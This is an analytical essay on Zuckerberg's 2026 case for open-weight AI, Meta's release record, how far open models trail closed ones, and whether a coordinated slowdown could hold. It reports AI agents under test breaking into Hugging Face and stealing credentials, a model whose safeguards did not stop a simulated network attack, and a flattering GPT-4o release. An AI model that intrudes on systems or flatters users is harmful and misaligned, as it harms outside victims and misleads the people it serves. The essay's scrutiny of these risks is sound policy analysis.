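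Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would make wide access to hacking tools much less dangerous. He proposes that, until then, laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers to help protect critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but he is in effect conceding that defenders need a head start, which they lose when everyone receives the model at once.

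### What Hugging Face did with an open model

Zuckerberg cited a real example, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. He wrote that companies handling such incidents had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), differs slightly, as it describes using an open model to analyse the attack. The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked this because the requests contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines to study more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

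So Hugging Face used the open model to find out what had happened. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face lists the repair of the flaw separately. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model they control, especially since the company didn't have to send stolen credentials outside its own systems. The case is not evidence that defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, because here the attacker found the flaws first.

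SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI's own models, with guardrails that OpenAI had deliberately loosened. Keeping the weights private did not protect Hugging Face, which helps Zuckerberg's case. But a closed provider can also lift guardrails for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered models to selected defenders. Vetted access is slower than downloading a model and depends on the provider's goodwill, but it doesn't give everyone else the same capabilities. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

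Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* suggests that this assumption still held in July 2026. The two government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack.

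The best American models in that comparison were closed. If their makers had published the weights, attackers would have had them too, and defenders would have had to rely on their greater computing power alone. Zuckerberg thinks that is enough, but the test suggests that part of the defenders' advantage currently comes from keeping the weights secret.

### The exception for biology

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that the subject calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He says bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". Until then, he wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials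 and approve new treatments faster.

Such attacks may be rare more because attackers lack skill than because they lack money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to spread anthrax but failed because it lacked the skill. If lack of skill has protected people, a model that supplies the skill removes that protection. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that models had not supplied it by mid-2025, at least to novices.

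Controlling materials is a good idea whether or not the weights are released. Waiting for examples is harder to defend, since nobody can recall released weights once an example appears. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that people can't correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The promise to adjust doesn't address this, since the first example could be the pandemic.

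### Who controls the AI

Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was more worried about centralization than about any of the specific risks other people raise. In the essay, he describes the most dangerous scenario as leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He argues that this could produce a single superintelligence that no other system can check, however responsible the laboratories' reasons.

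This is his best argument about a pause, but it applies only to some kinds. If a pause covered only releases, laboratories could keep training in private, as he fears. A pause on training would stop the private models too. Avoiding his worst case, in which a laboratory keeps its best model for itself, also doesn't require publishing weights, because the laboratory could sell access instead.

Zuckerberg also describes how a balance of power could fail. He writes that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else while using a fraction of the world's computers. He wants companies to devote "the significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals, but by his figure that would not be enough. A system 100 times as efficient as all others would match them with about 1% of the world's computing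 power, and with 10% it would be about eleven times as strong as the rest combined. The balance would survive only if others soon got the same improvements. Publication could help with that, as could several laboratories making the breakthrough at about the same time, which Zuckerberg also suggests.

After the break-ins, Anthony Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, questioned why Meta thinks that it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Giving everyone an agent distributes power among people only if the agents do what people want. Otherwise, it increases the number of agents that people have to control. Aguirre wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI and to favour AI tools that people can control.

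Zuckerberg's first answer is that no amount of time will produce one superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people's values conflict. That is probably true, but Aguirre is asking only for systems that stay under human control. Zuckerberg's second answer is that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, the companies must have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its users intend. But people often trust products that turn out to be unsafe. The flattering version of GPT-4o was already in wide use when OpenAI withdrew it. An agent may also book flights reliably for years without its users learning how it would behave if it could gain something by disobeying them.

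Open release doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it over closed release. Aguirre's objection is therefore to building such systems at all, and distributing them widely doesn't address it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued for decentralised AI for decades, and he agrees with Zuckerberg's stated goal. But he distinguishes power among a system's users from power over the system. In his view, if everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's terms, Meta has distributed only access. Shimabukuro, who surveyed the responses to the essay, quotes him comparing this to "home ownership in a company town".

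Zuckerberg offers some protection against this. He promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But their independence is limited, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Open weights are a better answer to Goertzel, because Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy. The next model still depends, though, on a company that can afford to train it and is willing to publish it.

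## Whether open releases would outlast a pause: Meta's record and the 2026 slowdown proposal

Open weights can defeat a pause only if someone keeps publishing new models near the frontier. Meta is a useful test case because it was once the best-known publisher of open-weight models, then stopped releasing its leading models, and later partly resumed.

### Meta closes and reopens its models

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then rebuilt its AI research. It released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists the model as available only through an API.

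This decision may have roughly doubled, for a while, how far open models trailed closed ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Muse Spark scored 155.1. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, had reached about the same score two months earlier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days after Muse Spark, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open models would probably have been about two months behind. The average lag Epoch AI found for the first five months of 2026 was four months.

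In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would soon resume releasing "some open source models". The same month, Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence without Llama 2's special terms for very large companies. A much bigger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so the model is open-weight but not strictly open source.

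Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its own framework for severe risks, and that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. Users can undo that training, so the thresholds matter more than the training does, provided they account for what the model could do without it.

Meta's best models are still closed. It introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, three days before it published Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, available through an API and a coding product but not as a download. Meta now publishes one model and sells access to stronger ones, whereas in July 2024 it gave away its best model.

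### Who kept publishing

Other companies took Meta's place in releasing open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, listed the key open-weight releases since 2023. LLaMA and its successors appear four times up to July 2024 and then not at all through August 2026. Of the ten models on the list from 2025 and 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

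Meta's retreat did not stop the supply of open-weight models, but it shows that a company can stop publishing when its interests or its view of the risks change, and Chinese companies can do the same. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, so this was not a sudden change of policy. Alibaba has published many other models but withheld some of its largest, much as Meta does now.

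The supply of open weights near the frontier therefore depends on perhaps half a dozen companies. It would survive the loss of any one of them, but a government with authority over several could quickly reduce it.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which was two days old and 177 days behind, so Muse Spark Open had lost that position within seven weeks.

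The lag varies. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 130 days behind in January 2025. There is no clear trend in these figures.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in late 2025 and later at four. The lag in hacking matters more to the argument about danger, and it was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model in that comparison was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since.

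All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, open models are further behind the laboratories than estimated, and a pause on training would also halt further training of those private models.

### If only the closed laboratories stop

Suppose every closed laboratory had stopped improving its models on 3 December 2026, and open developers had continued at the closed laboratories' previous pace. Open models would then take as long to reach the paused level as they were behind when the pause began. If that lag was 93 days, Raschka's figure, an open model would match Claude Fable 5.2 in early March 2027.

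Open developers may be faster or slower than that. If r is their pace after the pause begins divided by the closed laboratories' pace before it, the time to catch up is L ÷ r.

There is some evidence that r has been above 1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and found that task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. In 4.4 months, closed models go through 0.8 doublings, so task length grows about 1.74-fold. Open models need only 3.1 months for the same increase.

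The table shows the formula's results for a three-month lag. The second-row value comes from Mozilla's doubling times, and the slower paces are illustrative.

| What happens to open developers | r | Time to reach the paused level |
|---|---|---|
| They keep the closed laboratories' old pace | 1 | 3 months |
| They keep the faster pace Mozilla measured | 1.4 | about 2 months |
| They lose half their pace | 0.5 | 6 months |
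| They lose three quarters of their pace | 0.25 | 12 months |
| They stop too | 0 | never |

Even in the first row, the pause has an effect. After six months, the best model in the world would be an open one three months' progress beyond today's best, whereas without the pause the best model would be six months' progress beyond. A pause that binds only closed laboratories therefore delays the frontier by about L months, however much longer it lasts. The drawback is that nobody could monitor or withdraw the most capable models at the end of the pause. Whether a three-month delay is worth that depends on how people use the time.

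Distillation could change this result considerably. If open developers learn much of what they know from closed models, a pause would leave them without better models to learn from. They could still copy the paused models while those stay on sale, so they might reach the paused level on time and then slow down. If the closed laboratories also managed to block the copying, r would fall at once.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much progress in open models depends on distillation. Zuckerberg evidently thinks it matters, since in the August essay he called the ability of models to learn from other models an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works. If he is right, open developers would slow down after the closed laboratories stopped.

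### Chips and data centres

The last row of the table requires a way to bind open developers as well, and the most promising way is through computing power. Training a new model near the frontier takes many advanced chips in a building with a large power supply, and an open developer needs these before it has any weights to publish.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026. That is roughly ten times what LLaMA 65B took, and far more than a hobbyist could afford. Running a finished model is much easier. Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run Muse Spark Open. Limits on chips could therefore slow the training of the next model but would do little to stop people from running copies already in circulation.

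A fixed limit on training would also grow weaker with time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, took 500 septillion operations to train. About six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index with little more than 1% of that compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to error alone. Better methods probably explain part of it, and distillation may explain some of the rest. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict some kinds of research as well.

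In August, Zuckerberg wrote that export controls on chips had slowed foreign laboratories and that the United States should continue them. This makes it hard to cite him as evidence that AI's spread is unstoppable, since he thinks a government has already slowed it in a country that was trying hard to catch up. Moonshot still came within about three months of the frontier despite the controls, though nobody can say how close it would have come without them.

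### One company, one country or an agreement

Whether a pause can hold despite open releases depends heavily on who takes part. If only one company pauses, its closed competitors overtake it first. Open models make little difference in that case because they are further behind.

A pause by the United States alone would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. The argument from open weights fits this case best. Even here, much of the difficulty would remain if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, since Alibaba could keep improving Qwen4-Max in private. Publication would also let people in the United States download the stronger foreign models. Zuckerberg opposes restricting access to them, arguing that it would leave Americans with worse AI.

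An American pause might also slow China somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. The group, which publishes AI forecasts, would prefer international coordination but thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules and expand them. Its argument is much weaker if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research rather than on distillation.

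Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement with Washington and Beijing in the lead. It would limit how large training runs can be and restrict some dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two governments don't trust each other. The agreement would bind developers equally, whether or not they planned to publish their weights. It could fail if the governments refused to sign it or if inspectors couldn't catch cheating. Open weights wouldn't make either problem much worse, though each new release would raise the level of AI that remains available to everyone.

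Meta's record is good evidence that new open weights will keep appearing whatever one firm does. It is plausible that they would also keep appearing for some months whatever one government did, but this is untested and depends on which government. Neither point gives a reason to expect new frontier weights under an agreement that the main chip-producing and model-building countries enforce.

### Amodei's proposal

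The question became practical in September 2026, when Amodei published a three-step plan to curb AI development. Chen (2026) reported the plan on 12 September in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that laboratories had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The plan included a slowdown that companies and countries would coordinate, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

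The proposal was for a slowdown, not a pause. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast, and *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he does not favour an all-out halt. At a conference on 15 September, he said that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, so even a freeze would leave them room to gain more from it. Later at the same event, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that a company should stop if it finds its product unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia has an obvious interest in that answer because it sells the chips used for AI.

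Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). This gave the proposal the backing of the heads of four leading American laboratories, but none from China.

### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg (2026) responded on X on the evening of 15 September, without naming Amodei. He wrote that every laboratory has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at the pace that safe training requires. He argued that any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that laboratories also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He added that each laboratory can act alone, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security without calling for everyone else to do so first.

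He also recommended independent evaluators and repeated his August call for companies to commit most of their computing power to serving people. Later that month he told NBC News that he didn't think "some kind of industrywide coordination" was necessary, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

Neither the post nor Reuters' account of the interview mentions open weights. Zuckerberg argued that a coordinated slowdown was unnecessary. He did not argue, as some people do, that open weights make one impossible. He had good reason to make that argument if he believed it, since Meta was a month away from its largest open release in more than a year.

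His reasons are better for some dangers than for others. Customers will notice an agent that ignores their instructions, and they can switch to another. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and the victim was another company, so no customer could punish OpenAI by leaving.

Companies can be held liable for harm to outsiders, though often late. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, who alleged that it had misled consumers about the dangers of its platforms to children and teenagers. A settlement that large should make any company more careful, but it came years after the alleged harm began, and no settlement could make up for a disaster that killed many people.

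Zuckerberg's August essay itself contains the best objection to leaving each laboratory to act alone. He wrote that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't let its system direct a substantial amount of computing power to that purpose "will inherently fall behind". A cautious company would therefore lose ground unless its competitors were cautious too, which is the usual reason for coordination. Zuckerberg also wrote that if such a system showed signs of harmful behaviour, "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately", so he and Amodei may differ less about whether to coordinate than about how much evidence of danger to wait for.

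### The price of a month

Zuckerberg's August essay also included an argument against delay that he left out of the September post. He wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk while foreign models moved ahead. He considered even a two-month lead extremely valuable because competitors copy innovations so quickly.

By Raschka's figures, a one-month delay in December 2026 would have cut the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from about three months to about two. That loss is significant if a lead of that size matters as much as Zuckerberg thinks. But the United States would still have been ahead of China, and its lead would not necessarily have shrunk if China had joined the slowdown. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that taking more time may produce safer solutions when America leads by more than a few months. Meta's own delay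 of several months is consistent with this, since the other American laboratories kept working in the meantime.

His defence of distillation is harder to reconcile with his concern about the lead, because the freedom to distil also helps Chinese developers learn from American models. He wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and argues that American open models can't win without it. His position is also a change for Meta, whose Llama 2 licence prohibited distilling that model into a competitor.

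By November Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI laws and steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Meanwhile, Meta had accepted some coordination through the White House. On 3 December the administration announced that Meta and five other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September, days after Zuckerberg's interview with NBC. Safety teams and auditors do not slow development by themselves, so Meta could agree to them without accepting Amodei's slowdown.
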